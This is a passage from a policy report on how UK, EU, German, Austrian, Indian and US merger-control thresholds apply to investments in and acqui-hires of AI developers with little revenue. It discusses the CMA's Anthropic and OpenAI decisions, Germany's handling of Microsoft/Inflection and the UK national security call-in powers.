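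| UK share-of-supply test | The companies together supply or buy at least 25% of some good or service in the UK, and the deal increases that share; since 2025, one of them must also have UK turnover above £10 million | Only if the CMA measures the share by something other than sales |
| UK hybrid test (since 2025) | One company supplies or buys at least 33% of some good or service in the UK and has UK turnover above £350 million; the other has a link to the UK | Yes |

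The EU figures come from the Merger Regulation of 2004, which also exempts a deal if every company involved makes more than two-thirds of its EU turnover in the same member state. The £70 million threshold comes from the Enterprise Act 2002. The Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 raised it and added the hybrid test. According to Burges Salmon's *Recent developments in the UK merger control and antitrust regimes*, the new tests cover mergers completed since 1 January 2025 and planned mergers that the CMA began formally investigating after that date.

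The EU tests require at least two of the companies in a deal to have substantial European sales. If a single company buys a developer without such sales, the deal does not meet the tests, however large the buyer is. Companies must notify the Commission of any deal that does meet them. Notification is voluntary in the UK, according to the CMA's *Mergers how they are investigated*, so the CMA has staff who look for deals worth investigating.

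The UK turnover test counts only UK sales, which makes it harder to meet than the $500 million test in the US state laws. The £100 million threshold is about $126 million at the exchange rate the CMA used in late 2024, so a developer that makes a tenth of its sales in the UK would need worldwide revenue of about $1.26 billion to meet it. OpenAI's estimated revenue in 2023 was $780 million (see the previous section). If a tenth of this came from the UK, OpenAI was below even the old £70 million threshold a year after it released ChatGPT.

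The share-of-supply test is more flexible because the CMA can choose both the good or service and the way of measuring it, but the two companies' activities must overlap. A merger meets the test if one company supplies 24% of a service and the other 2%, but not if one supplies 60% and the other none. The hybrid test does not require an overlap. Under *Part 3 Mergers* of the amended Enterprise Act, the same side of the deal must have both the 33% share and the £350 million turnover, and the other side needs only a link such as UK activities or UK customers.

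### Amazon's partnership with Anthropic

Amazon invested $1.25 billion in Anthropic in September 2023 and $2.75 billion in March 2024, in exchange for notes convertible into non-voting shares. Amazon Web Services (AWS), its cloud business, became Anthropic's primary cloud provider. Anthropic agreed to offer future models through Bedrock, an AWS service that gives businesses access to AI models. Neither arrangement was exclusive. Amazon also gained the right to consult and advise Anthropic's managers on significant business issues. It would be told first of any potential change in control of Anthropic so that it could make a counteroffer, according to the CMA's summary of *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC*.

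The CMA sent Amazon an enquiry letter in April 2024 and concluded in September that it had no jurisdiction. *Amazon.com Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (CMA, 2024) explains why. Both companies were enterprises, so the CMA first considered whether Amazon had gained material influence over Anthropic. Amazon said it had not. The CMA replied that a supplier of computing power can gain such influence if the developer comes to depend on it, and that consultation rights can contribute. The CMA left the question open because the partnership met neither of the size tests then in force.

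Anthropic's UK turnover in its last financial year did not exceed £70 million. The CMA withheld the exact figure, but the result is unsurprising, since £70 million was about $88 million and Anthropic's worldwide revenue in 2023 was under $100 million. For the share-of-supply test, the CMA collected information from the two companies and from third parties. It tried various descriptions of what the companies sold and various ways of measuring their shares, and found no combination under which they reached 25%.

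The CMA did not publish the descriptions it tried. The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group whose members include Amazon, had argued in its submission that none would meet the test. The two companies overlapped only in developing foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, and the CMA had identified more than 300 competitors in that field. Amazon's share of cloud services was much larger, but Anthropic sold no cloud services, so the deal could not increase that share.

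The CMA therefore decided the case on size and made no finding on whether the partnership harmed competition. The EU tests would not have applied either, however much influence Amazon had, because Anthropic's worldwide revenue was too low for its EU sales to reach €100 million.

### Whether the hybrid test would have changed the result

The hybrid test came into force after Amazon's 2023 and 2024 investments, so it does not apply to them. Had it been in force, Amazon would easily have met the turnover condition, because the £350 million threshold is less than a thousandth of its 2023 worldwide turnover of $575 billion. Anthropic had UK customers, so it had the necessary UK link.

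The 33% share is less certain. In January 2025 the CMA provisionally found that AWS and Microsoft were among the largest cloud providers in the UK, which makes a share of that size plausible but does not prove it. The CMA could also have looked at a narrower cloud service or a different business, such as UK e-book sales, since the 33% share need not be in anything related to AI.

The partnership would therefore probably have passed the size step, and the CMA would have had to decide whether Amazon had material influence over Anthropic. Two months later it had to decide the same question about Google, Anthropic's other large technology investor.

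### Two cases that turned on influence

| Partnership and date of decision | Influence | UK turnover test | Share-of-supply test | Deciding step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon and Anthropic, September 2024 | Left open | Not met | Not met | Size |
| Alphabet and Anthropic, November 2024 | No material influence | Not met | Left open | Influence |
| Microsoft and OpenAI, March 2025 | Material influence since 2019, but no later rise to de facto control | Left open | Left open | Influence |

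Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, had bought non-voting shares in Anthropic, lent it money and supplied it with computing power. The CMA concluded in *Alphabet Inc.’s partnership with Anthropic PBC* (2024) that none of this gave Google material influence over Anthropic. Google had no votes and no board seat. It had consultation rights, but other investors, whose interests might differ from Google's, had the same or similar rights. Anthropic also bought computing power from Amazon, sold its models through several channels and raised money from a range of investors. The companies' internal documents showed a great deal of contact, mostly technical.

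Anthropic's UK turnover was again too low to meet the turnover test, but this did not decide the case. The CMA also considered whether the partnership might meet the share-of-supply test, partly because Google and Anthropic offered two of the world's leading models, and did not reach a conclusion. If Google had had material influence over Anthropic, the CMA might have had jurisdiction despite Anthropic's low revenue.

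Much of this reasoning would also apply to Amazon, which held non-voting instruments and was one of several investors. Amazon's case for having no influence was somewhat weaker, because it was the primary cloud provider and had the right to hear first about a change of control, but the CMA would still more likely than not have found no material influence. In that case, the hybrid test would have led to the same outcome for a different reason.

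Microsoft's influence over OpenAI was much stronger. It had invested more than $13 billion since 2019 and had been OpenAI's exclusive supplier of computing power. Microsoft acknowledged during the inquiry that it had had material influence since 2019, so the CMA asked only whether this had risen to de facto control. It looked particularly at November 2023, when OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive and Microsoft offered to hire him and any staff who wanted to follow. Altman returned within days. The CMA's *Microsoft Corporation’s partnership with OpenAI, Inc* (2025) found "a high level of material influence" but no control, partly because OpenAI had recently become freer to buy computing power elsewhere.

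This outcome was not explicitly based on revenue, but a footnote in the decision gives OpenAI's lack of UK sales as one reason the CMA did not investigate in 2019, when Microsoft first gained its influence. The other reason was that the AI sector was at a much earlier stage. By the time of the 2023 inquiry, it was too late to act on the 2019 events, because the CMA must refer a completed merger for an in-depth investigation within four months of the merger or of its main facts becoming known, whichever is later. Germany's competition authority, which the next section discusses, also found that OpenAI had too little business in the country when Microsoft first invested.

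The 2019 decision is the best evidence in the three cases that low revenue can prevent review of a lasting change in influence. OpenAI's lack of UK sales was only one of the CMA's two reasons, and the CMA was setting priorities rather than ruling on a threshold. But a formal ruling would probably also have left the deal unreviewed, because OpenAI had no UK turnover and, without UK sales, it would have been hard to show that the deal increased Microsoft's share of any market.

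### What low turnover indicates about competition

Buying a company with few sales usually changes little in a market, and reviewing the deal can do harm. The CCIA warned that a long inquiry could delay money Anthropic needed in a fast-moving field and do lasting damage to its position, even if the CMA eventually approved the deal. Investors might also become warier of other AI companies. The CCIA argued that if a buyer later used its position to raise prices or lower quality, new competitors would enter the market. Authorities could still use market studies and rules against anti-competitive conduct once they had evidence of how companies behave.

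Turnover measures last year's sales, but a buyer pays for the sales it expects in the future. Amazon invested $4 billion in Anthropic, more than 40 times Anthropic's 2023 worldwide revenue, without gaining control of the company. According to the CMA, OpenAI had no UK sales in 2019 and worldwide revenue of about $3.5 billion in 2024. For companies like these, low turnover mostly shows that the investment was made early in the company's growth.

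New competitors also seem unlikely to appear as readily as the CCIA expects. The CMA considers access to large amounts of computing power critical for developing highly capable models, so a serious entrant needs a lot of money and a willing supplier. Several of the companies best placed to provide funding and computing power already have stakes in existing developers. The four-month limit adds to the problem because the CMA must act when the evidence about a young company is weakest and cannot reopen the deal once the company's sales have grown.

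But a high price does not show that a deal will harm competition. Anthropic's revenue has grown enormously since Amazon and Google invested, which fits the CCIA's claim that such partnerships can help a developer become a serious competitor. The investors held non-voting stakes, though, and a full takeover by either might have turned out differently. Low turnover is a reasonable sign that a deal is harmless when the target is an ordinary small business, but a poor one when the price is many times the target's revenue, because the buyer then expects the target to become much larger.

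### The example developer

The example developer's deal meets neither EU test. Both tests require at least two companies with EU turnover, and the developer has none, though the cloud company that invested $2 billion may have billions. A minority stake may not give the investor decisive influence either.

The deal also fails all three UK tests. The developer has no UK turnover and supplies nothing in the UK, so it adds nothing to the investor's share of supply. The investor might meet both of its conditions under the hybrid test, but the developer lacks the necessary UK link because it has no staff or customers there.

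That last result could easily change if the developer opened a small research office in London, because the hybrid test could then apply even without any sales. The CMA would have to consider whether the investor had material influence, and the facts would be less favourable to the investor than they were to Google. Anthropic had several investors and suppliers, whereas the example developer has raised all its money from one company. Ineffable Intelligence is based in London and has no product yet. If a large technology company gained material influence over it, the hybrid test could give the CMA jurisdiction where the turnover test could not.

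The UK government has proposed narrowing the CMA's discretion over both steps. According to A&O Shearman's *UK antitrust regime set for further reform as government pushes growth agenda*, the CMA could measure shares of supply only by value, cost, price, quantity, capacity or number of workers. It would also have to judge influence by a fixed list of factors, such as a shareholding of at least 15%. Companies have long complained that the present tests are unpredictable. In its *CGSH response to DBT competition reform consultation*, the law firm Cleary Gottlieb accuses the CMA of stretching them to reach deals with minimal connection to the UK. In its *Refining our Competition Regime Consultation*, the CMA supports the fixed lists, which it considers close to its current practice.

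Capacity and number of workers would stay on the list. This matters for low-revenue developers because the CMA could still compare companies by their computing capacity or research staff, and not only by what they sell. HSF Kramer's *King's Speech* reports that the government announced a Competition Reform Bill in May 2026, but in late October the consultation page for the UK government's *Refining our competition regime* still showed no outcome.

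## Deal value as a trigger: Germany's transaction value threshold

In 2017 Germany added a test to its merger control, called the transaction value threshold, that considers the price of a deal as well as the companies' turnover. The Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, has since applied it to Microsoft's deals with two AI developers, OpenAI and Inflection AI. Both prices were high enough, but the authority could not review either deal because the developers did too little business in Germany at the time.

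### Why Germany added a price test

Before the change, companies had to notify a merger only if their combined worldwide turnover exceeded €500 million, one had German turnover above €25 million, and another had German turnover above €5 million, according to CMS's *Germany merger control amendment introduces additional filing threshold* (2017). The purchase of a company with German turnover below €5 million was not reviewed, whatever the price. Facebook's $19 billion purchase of WhatsApp in 2014 fell below the German thresholds even though millions of Germans used the messaging service.

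Noerr's *Acqui-hire* (2024) explains that legislators introduced the new test because turnover may not reflect a company's value in digital markets. That value may lie in the company's users and in network effects, which make a service more useful as more people join it. Legislators were most concerned about "killer acquisitions", in which an established company buys a young one before it can become a serious rival.

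### The five conditions

The test in section 35(1a) of the German Competition Act has five conditions, all of which must hold. The table shows the figures in force since 2021 and those proposed in a 2026 government bill.

| Condition | Since 2021 | 2026 bill |
|---|---|---|
| Combined worldwide turnover of all parties | above €500 million | above €750 million |
| German turnover of one party | above €50 million | above €75 million |
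| German turnover of every other party | no more than €17.5 million | no limit, but above €20 million the ordinary turnover test applies as well |
| Value of what the buyer pays | above €400 million | above €400 million |
| Target's operations in Germany | substantial | substantial, or expected to become so |

The current figures come from CMS's *German federal court confirms FCO's interpretation of transaction value thresholds*, and the bill's figures come from the Bundesregierung's *Entwurf eines Zwölften Gesetzes zur Änderung des Gesetzes gegen Wettbewerbsbeschränkungen* (2026).

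A large buyer can meet both minimum turnover conditions alone, so the target needs no revenue. This is the main difference from the EU tests, which require at least two companies with European sales. But PYMNTS's *The Transaction Value Threshold in Germany* points out that a high price is not enough. A foreign buyer with no German sales could pay €10 billion for an AI laboratory without meeting the test.

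The price includes everything of monetary value that the seller receives, plus any debts the buyer takes on. The deal must also count as a merger, but the buyer needs to gain only "competitively significant influence" over the target, not the control that EU law requires.

The threshold requires operations in Germany because a country needs some link to a deal to claim jurisdiction over it. Sales are the usual link, but a test for companies with few sales needs another measure. The German and Austrian authorities explain their approach in joint guidance, published in English by Austria's authority, the BWB, as *Guidance on Transaction Value Thresholds for Mandatory Pre-merger Notification* (2018). Under the guidance, the Bundeskartellamt can use monthly active users in place of turnover for a digital service, as a LexBlog article on the Inflection case explains. For other industries, it looks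 for a measure that is customary and hard to manipulate. Research in Germany can also be enough if it is aimed at a future product, even before the company has any customers.

For an AI developer, this effectively replaces a revenue trigger with a user trigger. A developer that offers a free chatbot can meet the condition without earning anything. A laboratory that has not released a product has no users, so it can meet the condition only through research or other activities in Germany.

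### Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 as part of a partnership that gave it access to OpenAI's technology. The two companies deepened the partnership in 2021, and in January 2023 Microsoft announced a further investment of several billion dollars. The Bundeskartellamt's *Cooperation between Microsoft and OpenAI currently not subject to merger control*, published in November 2023, explains why none of these steps required notification.

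The authority concluded that in 2019, or in 2021 at the latest, Microsoft had gained enough influence over OpenAI for their relationship to count as a merger. But it found that OpenAI's operations in Germany were not substantial until 2023, when Microsoft's influence was no longer new. Strengthening an existing link can count as a new merger, so the authority also examined the 2023 investment and the new contracts that came with it. It found no increase in influence that mattered for competition.

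Timing decided the outcome, because Microsoft gained its influence over OpenAI before OpenAI had many users in Germany. The first $1 billion alone was about twice the €400 million threshold, and Microsoft's turnover easily met the other conditions. If Microsoft had first invested in 2023, the parties would probably have had to notify the investment. The British inquiry ran into a similar timing problem.

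An early investor in any successful AI developer could benefit from the same sequence of events. Andreas Mundt, the authority's president, said it would look again if Microsoft's influence grew, but the authority still could not review the original investment.

### Microsoft and Inflection

Inflection AI was a developer with high capability and low revenue. Mustafa Suleyman, Karén Simonyan and Reid Hoffman founded it in 2022. It raised about $1.5 billion, trained its own large language models and offered a free chatbot called Pi. In March 2024 Microsoft hired Suleyman, Simonyan and most of Inflection's 70 staff for a new unit, Microsoft AI. Microsoft also obtained a non-exclusive licence to Inflection's model and entered into funding agreements with the company. The press reported that Microsoft paid about $650 million. Inflection continued to exist but switched from its chatbot to helping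 businesses use AI.

Microsoft did not buy Inflection's shares, and it denied that the deal was a merger. According to Noerr, Microsoft told the CMA that Inflection's staff had resigned and signed individual contracts with Microsoft, and that it had acquired only "factors of production". The three European authorities that examined the deal rejected this view, but only one of them could assess the deal's effect on competition.

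| Authority | Was it a merger? | Could the authority review it? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK Competition and Markets Authority | Yes | Yes | Cleared, September 2024 |
| European Commission | Yes | No, because turnover was too low | No decision, September 2024 |
| Bundeskartellamt | Yes | No, because Pi had too few German users | Proceedings dropped, November 2024 |

The British inquiry took about seven weeks. The CMA opened it formally on 16 July 2024 and cleared the deal on 4 September (CMA, *Microsoft / Inflection inquiry*, 2024). Inflection's sales were almost certainly far below the £70 million that the UK turnover test then required, so the CMA must have relied on its more flexible share-of-supply test. It found no serious threat to competition because few people used Inflection's products.

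The European Commission also reached no decision. The deal fell below the EU's turnover thresholds, but seven member states asked the Commission to examine it anyway. They withdrew their requests after the EU's highest court ruled in the Illumina case, covered in the next section, that the Commission could not take on such cases. According to Foo Yun Chee's Reuters report *No merger scrutiny of Microsoft's hiring of Inflection staff, EU says*, the Commission nevertheless called the agreements a structural change in the market that amounted to a merger. Microsoft maintained that hiring people promotes competition and should not count as a merger.

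The Bundeskartellamt then took up the case and, in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), treated the hiring and the rights to Inflection's technology together as a de facto takeover. It found that the consideration exceeded €400 million, but it judged the number of Pi users in Germany too low for substantial operations and ended its proceedings. The announcement gives neither the number of users in Germany nor the number that would have been enough. Inflection had said in March 2024 that Pi had six million monthly users worldwide, but much of that audience was outside Germany.

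The ruling on staff changed the Bundeskartellamt's position. In 2017 it had prohibited the German ticket seller Eventim from buying Four Artists, a booking agency for musicians. Two years later, Four Artists' managing director and 27 of its 45 employees moved to a new Eventim subsidiary. Mundt called this annoying, but the authority did not intervene. After Inflection, a buyer can no longer assume that hiring a company's staff instead of buying its shares puts the deal outside German merger control.

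The failure to review the deal in Germany probably did little harm. The CMA examined the same deal in the UK and cleared it, and Pi's German audience, which was too small to allow a review, also suggests that the effect on German consumers was small. But both findings concern chatbots that people were already using. Wolters Kluwer's *Microsoft/Inflection* argues that authorities should also consider the market for skilled staff, where a few large employers could eventually hold down pay and conditions. It suggests that authorities could have required Microsoft to lend some of the new employees to a competitor, for a fee, until that competitor was established. Such a remedy would be difficult to apply to people who are free to resign, and the commentary acknowledges the tension with employees' right to choose their work.

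Other technology companies have since made similar deals. Amazon hired the founders of Adept and licensed its technology in June 2024, and Google did the same with Character.AI that August. Google hired the leaders of the coding startup Windsurf in July 2025, and Nvidia hired those of the chip designer Groq that December. Press reports valued the last three deals at roughly $2.7 billion, $2.4 billion and $20 billion. All three are several times the German price threshold, so whether Germany could review such a deal would again depend on what the target does in Germany.

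### What the courts count as substantial operations

The price of a deal is usually easy to establish, but parties have repeatedly litigated how much business a target must do in Germany for the threshold to apply, and the courts have not been consistent.

The software company Adobe bought Magento, whose software runs online shops, and Marketo, which automates marketing, in 2018. It did not notify either deal in Germany. The Bundeskartellamt opened proceedings afterwards, on the grounds that Adobe should have done so, and charged the company for the costs. In February 2025, the Düsseldorf Court of Appeals overturned the charges. A LexBlog article on the judgments lists the evidence the court found insufficient:

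- Magento had 135 German customers in a potential market of about 550,000 online shops, and Marketo had 55 in a potential market of about 150,000.
- Magento had seven employees in Germany, about 1% of its workforce, and they also served Austria and Switzerland.
- Magento's German subsidiary did no real business of its own, and Marketo's German office closed shortly after the purchase.
- The companies offered websites or software in German.

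The court also held that the price test applies only where turnover fails to reflect the target's competitive position. It found that turnover did reflect the position of both targets, because they had been selling established products for years. The Bundeskartellamt had pointed out that Adobe paid several times the targets' annual turnover. The court replied that this proves little, because prices of five to ten times turnover are common in the technology industry.

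Four months later, Germany's highest civil court, the Federal Court of Justice, took a broader view in a case about Meta's 2022 purchase of Kustomer. Kustomer sold software that businesses use to communicate with their customers, earned its money from licence fees, and had little turnover in Germany. The Bundeskartellamt had approved the deal, but Meta went to court over the fee, arguing that it had not been required to notify the deal. The Düsseldorf court had agreed in 2022, because only the businesses that paid for the software chose between Kustomer and its competitors.

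The Federal Court of Justice reversed that ruling on 17 June 2025. Perkins Coie's *German Court Clarifies Scope Of "Substantial Domestic Operations"* (2025) explains that Kustomer's handling of German consumers' data for German businesses counted as an operation in Germany, even though Kustomer had no contracts with those consumers. The court considered this data central to the service and to Kustomer's potential as a competitor. It held that the test excludes only marginal operations, and that the number of consumers, but generally not turnover, is a valid measure of the extent of a company's operations in Germany. It left open whether handling German consumers' data for businesses based abroad would also count.

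The ruling also gave more weight to price than the Düsseldorf court had. According to Chambers' *Merger Control 2026* (2026), the judges saw the gap between Kustomer's high price and its low German turnover as a sign that turnover did not reflect the company's potential. This is a sensible use of price, though it makes the test harder to apply in advance. A buyer knows the price but may not know how many Germans use the target's technology through another company's product.

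The Kustomer ruling matters for AI developers mainly because many of them sell to other businesses. A developer with no consumer product in Germany might still have substantial operations there if German companies use its model to process messages from large numbers of customers. The ruling would not have changed the Inflection decision on the facts the Bundeskartellamt gave, because the authority counted Pi's users directly and found too few.

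### The number of cases and the cost of filing

Companies had notified about 130 deals because of the price test by late 2024, mostly in technology and pharmaceuticals, according to Noerr. The German government puts the current rate at about 30 a year. The cost estimates in its bill assume 728 preliminary merger reviews a year in total, so the price test accounts for around 4% of them.

The estimates also give an idea of what an unnecessary filing costs. A preliminary review costs a company roughly €19,000, made up of about 60 hours of staff time and €15,000 in legal fees, plus an official fee that would average €10,000 under the bill. For a deal worth more than €400 million, this is less than 0.01% of the price. An in-depth review costs around €240,000 before official fees, but the authority opens only a handful each year. Delay and uncertainty probably worry buyers more than the filing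 costs do, because the parties are not allowed to complete a notifiable deal before the authority approves it.

### The reform proposed in 2026

In November 2024, the month of the Inflection decision, Mundt proposed lowering the test's price threshold from €400 million to €300 million and counting a target's possible future operations in Germany. The lower threshold would not have changed the result in either Microsoft case, because both deals exceeded €400 million. The German government kept the existing price threshold but took up the idea of counting future operations.

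Its bill, the twelfth amendment to the Competition Act, would extend the test to a target that is expected to have substantial operations in Germany. The explanatory notes name Microsoft's deals with OpenAI and Inflection as mergers that the Bundeskartellamt could not examine under the present wording. They set limits on the forecast:

- It should normally look no more than two years ahead. In exceptional cases it can look further, but three to five years is generally the maximum.
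- It needs concrete support, such as a company's record of launching similar products in Germany. A merely conceivable launch is not enough.
- Research abroad can count if its results will foreseeably reach German markets. The further a project is from the market, the harder this is to show.

The notes suggest digital products that companies develop abroad for users worldwide as a typical case. This description fits most chatbots.

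The reform might not have closed the gap in OpenAI's case. The Bundeskartellamt found that OpenAI's German operations became substantial only in 2023, so even a perfect two-year forecast in 2019 would have left Microsoft's first investment unreviewed. The authority would have needed one of the longer, exceptional forecasts. A two-year forecast in 2021 could have reached 2023, but OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until November 2022, so an official who predicted its popularity in 2021 would have had little evidence to cite.

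Inflection would have been an easier case in one respect, because its chatbot, Pi, was already available. But the company was about to turn away from Pi, so the chatbot's German audience was unlikely to grow. The Bundeskartellamt would have had to rely on other signs that the notes allow, such as the services likely to reach Germany after the merger or the loss of a potential competitor there. Microsoft hired the team to improve consumer products it also offers in Germany, so this argument would have had a reasonable chance of succeeding.

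To offset the wider test, the bill would let companies submit a short notice instead of a full filing when only the price test applies. They would describe their activities, any overlaps and their reasons for the deal. If the Bundeskartellamt did not ask for a full filing within two weeks, the deal would be approved. The authority should ask for one unless it can clearly rule out an in-depth review. The government expects the wider test to add only about two cases a year, for a total of 32, and 30 of these to end with the notice.

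A&O Shearman's *German Merger Control Amendments* (2026) calls this relief welcome but modest. Companies on a tight timetable may prepare the full filing anyway, in case the authority asks for it. How much work the procedure saves will depend on how cautious officials are when they have two weeks and little information.

The bill would also raise all the turnover thresholds (see the table above) to reduce routine filings. The Bundeskartellamt objected that higher domestic thresholds could leave a gap in protection, according to SZA's *Mandanteninformation Kartellrecht* (2026). The authority would also have preferred to replace the condition about operations with one about a deal's effects in Germany. The Monopolies Commission, which advises the government, had suggested dropping the local condition entirely.

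Business groups want less intervention. In *12. Amendment to the German Act Against Restraints of Competition (GWB)*, the Federation of German Industries (BDI) complains that the increase in the turnover thresholds is too small and that the wider price test creates new uncertainty. The second complaint has some merit, because a company can count its current German users but can only guess what an official will expect two years from now. The Bundeskartellamt is due to publish new guidance by the end of July 2027, which may help, but it cannot make the success of a new AI product predictable.

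The cabinet adopted the bill on 15 July 2026 (BKM, *Bundeskabinett bringt Novelle des Wettbewerbsrecht auf den Weg*, 2026). In the latest step on record, experts disagreed about the reform at a hearing in the Bundestag, the German parliament, as Jeglinski (2026) reported in *Unterschiedliche Auffassungen zur Kartellrechtsnovelle* on 14 October.

### The example developer under the German test

The example developer's $2 billion deal is far above the €400 million price threshold. Its investor, a large cloud company, very probably meets both minimum turnover conditions. The stake might give the investor competitively significant influence because the developer has no other large source of money, though this would depend on the contract. But the deal fails the present test because the developer has no users, staff or research in Germany.

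The bill would change this result only if the developer was likely to enter the German market soon. If it planned to release its model worldwide within a year, the Bundeskartellamt could probably review the investment. But the developer uses the model only internally, and if it has no plans for a product, the authority would have no basis for forecasting market entry.

Safe Superintelligence is in much the same position. Nvidia's reported $5 billion investment is more than ten times the price threshold, but FutureSearch's median forecast for the laboratory's first frontier model is April 2031, nearly five years after the deal. A trigger that requires a foreseeable product will tend to miss a company that has chosen to do years of research first, however much an investor pays for a stake.

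### Deal-value tests in Austria, India and the United States

Austria introduced its transaction value test in the same year as Germany, with lower thresholds. The price threshold is €200 million, and the companies need combined turnover of €300 million worldwide and €15 million in Austria. The target must also have significant operations in Austria. In practice, the Austrian authority assumes that a target does not meet this condition if its domestic turnover is below €1 million and fairly reflects its competitive position. In March 2025, an Austrian court applied the condition strictly and stopped the authority from reviewing the purchase of the medical device company JenaValve by its competitor Edwards. The Bundeskartellamt had dropped its own review of the same deal.

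India has had a deal-value test since September 2024, with a threshold of 20 billion rupees (roughly $240 million). Perkins Coie notes that the test measures the target's presence in India as a share of its worldwide business, generally 10% of its revenue, business users or the value of goods sold through it, depending on the sector. A ratio is precise, but it favours companies that are large elsewhere. A service with one million users in India and 20 million worldwide would fall below 10%, while one with 100,000 users in India and 500,000 worldwide would exceed it.

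The United States has used deal size as a trigger for merger notification since the 1970s, under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act. In 2026 the basic threshold is $133.9 million. Between that figure and about $535 million, the companies must also have sales or assets of a certain size. Above the higher figure, they generally have to notify whatever their size. The Act does not require an American target to have any customers, so a full takeover of the example developer for $2 billion would be notifiable if the developer is American. The $2 billion minority investment in it would be too, but only if the investor received voting shares.

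That exception matters because Amazon and Google both took non-voting interests in Anthropic. A non-exclusive licence with job offers also generally falls outside the Act, since the buyer acquires neither shares nor exclusive rights. This may be one reason licence-and-hire deals have become popular. The Federal Trade Commission, one of the two US competition authorities, reportedly began investigating the Inflection deal in June 2024, and the outcome was still pending in early 2025. The American test therefore doesn't have the problem that made the German one fail, but companies can escape it more easily by changing the form of the deal.

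### Mergers just below the American thresholds

The American thresholds have been in place long enough for economists to study what happens to deals that fall below them. Thomas Wollmann's *Stealth Consolidation* (2019) examines a sudden change in 2001, when Congress raised the main deal-size threshold from $15 million to $50 million and the number of notifications fell by roughly 70%. The authorities could still challenge the smaller deals, because the ban on anti-competitive mergers covered deals of every size, but they no longer received advance warning of them.

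Wollmann compared the newly exempt mergers with larger ones that companies still had to notify. Investigations of the exempt mergers fell almost to zero, and mergers between competitors became much more common in that group. The larger mergers showed no similar change. This is strong evidence that notification deters harmful deals, because both groups faced the same economic conditions and only one lost the duty to notify. It also suggests that the power to review a deal is of little use if the authority does not hear about it.

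In *Killer Acquisitions*, Colleen Cunningham, Florian Ederer and Song Ma (2021) followed more than 16,000 drug projects. Among acquired projects, those that competed with the buyer's existing drugs or projects were 23.4% less likely to continue in development than those that did not. The difference was greatest where the buyer had few other competitors or its patents still had many years to run, which fits the explanation that buyers were protecting existing profits. Cunningham, Ederer and Ma estimate that 5.3% to 7.4% of the acquisitions were killer acquisitions, and they found disproportionately many of these just below the American notification threshold.

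Both studies support a price trigger with a fairly low threshold, but their findings apply only partly to AI. Drug projects are unusually easy to track because companies test each one in registered stages for a specific disease. AI research is harder to track because a team can move to a new employer and continue much the same work under another name. Microsoft put Inflection's staff to work on Microsoft products, so their research continued, but Inflection's independent chatbot lost most of the people who had built it.

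A drug company can sometimes keep a small acquisition below the American threshold by paying slightly less. The known deals for leading AI developers have cost hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, so a small discount would not bring them under it. A buyer would gain more by investing before the developer has users in Germany or, in the United States, by choosing non-voting shares or a licence.

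## Powers to call in deals that no threshold catches

A call-in power lets an authority review a deal that the parties don't have to notify, whatever the deal's price or the target's sales or number of users, if it suspects a particular kind of harm. The town council in the first section could similarly let its fire inspector visit any restaurant that looked dangerous, including the crowded 40-seat cellar bar that the 50-seat rule left out. But the bar's owner would not know in advance whether to expect an inspection, and the inspector would first have to hear about the bar.

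Since January 2022, the UK government has had the power to call in deals that may endanger national security, even if they meet no threshold. Nine EU countries have a similar power over deals that may harm competition. Both types of power can apply to the purchase of an AI developer that has never sold anything.

### The UK National Security and Investment Act

The National Security and Investment Act 2021 lets ministers call in a deal if they reasonably suspect that it has created, or may create, a risk to national security. The Investment Security Unit in the Cabinet Office handles the cases. Reviews under the Act are separate from the CMA's merger control and do not consider competition.

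The power applies when someone gains control of a company or an asset. Under the Act, an investor gains control of a company when its share of the stock or votes rises above 25% or 50%, or reaches 75%. It also does so if it can pass or block any class of company resolution, or if it acquires material influence over the company's policy, the same low standard that the CMA considered in the Anthropic cases. Assets include source code, algorithms and other valuable know-how, so a licence can trigger the power even if nobody buys shares. In July 2022, for example, the government stopped the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a company in Beijing.

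The Act sets no minimum turnover, share of supply or price, but it requires a link to the UK. It covers a foreign company only if the company carries on activities in the UK or supplies goods or services to people there, and a foreign asset only if someone uses it in connection with such activities or supplies.

Buyers must notify some deals and wait for approval before completing them. As White & Case's *UK FDI* explains, this duty depends on whether the target carries out specified activities in a sensitive sector in the UK. The regulations list 17 such sectors, including AI, computing hardware and defence. The duty applies when a buyer passes one of the share or voting levels, but not when it gains only material influence or buys an asset. A notifiable deal completed without approval is void, and the buyer risks a fine of up to £10 million or 5% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is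 higher.

The AI sector covers only companies that research AI, or develop products that use it, for one of three purposes: identifying or tracking objects, people or events; advanced robotics; and cyber security. A general-purpose model can recognise objects in photographs and find flaws in software, so its developer may well be covered. But the developer could argue that it did not build the model for those purposes.

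After accepting a notification, the government has 30 working days to clear the deal or call it in. A full review lasts up to 30 more working days, which the government can extend by 45, and any further extension needs the buyer's agreement. Paul, Weiss' *UK National Security and Investment Act 2025-26 Annual Report Published* puts the total for complex deals at about 110 working days, and notes that officials increasingly send requests for information, which pause the review period. If nobody notified the government of a deal, it can call the deal in within six months of learning about it and generally within five years of completion, though the five-year limit does not apply if the buyer ignored a duty to notify.

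A review ends with either a clearance or a final order. According to the UK government's *Notices of final orders under the National Security and Investment Act 2021* (2022), an order can impose conditions on a deal, prohibit it or unwind it. In November 2022 the government ordered the chipmaker Nexperia to sell at least 86% of Newport Wafer Fab, a semiconductor factory in Wales. Nexperia had fully owned the factory for more than a year.

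### How often the UK government intervenes

The unit received 1,324 notifications in the year to 31 March 2026. Clifford Chance's *NSIA Annual Report 2025-26* (2026) breaks these down into 1,135 compulsory, 147 voluntary and 42 retrospective notifications. The total two years earlier was 906, according to the UK government's *National Security and Investment Act 2021*. The other figures in the table come from Bristows' *NSIA report no 5* and Travers Smith's *NSI Act Annual Report 2026*.

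| | 2024–25 | 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Notifications received | 1,143 | 1,324 |
| Notifications reviewed | 1,079 | 1,220 |
| Share of reviewed notifications called in | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| All deals called in, including those not notified | 56 | 60 |
| Deals cleared after a call-in | 35 | 44 |
| Deals withdrawn after a call-in | 5 | 4 |
| Final orders | 17 | 9 |

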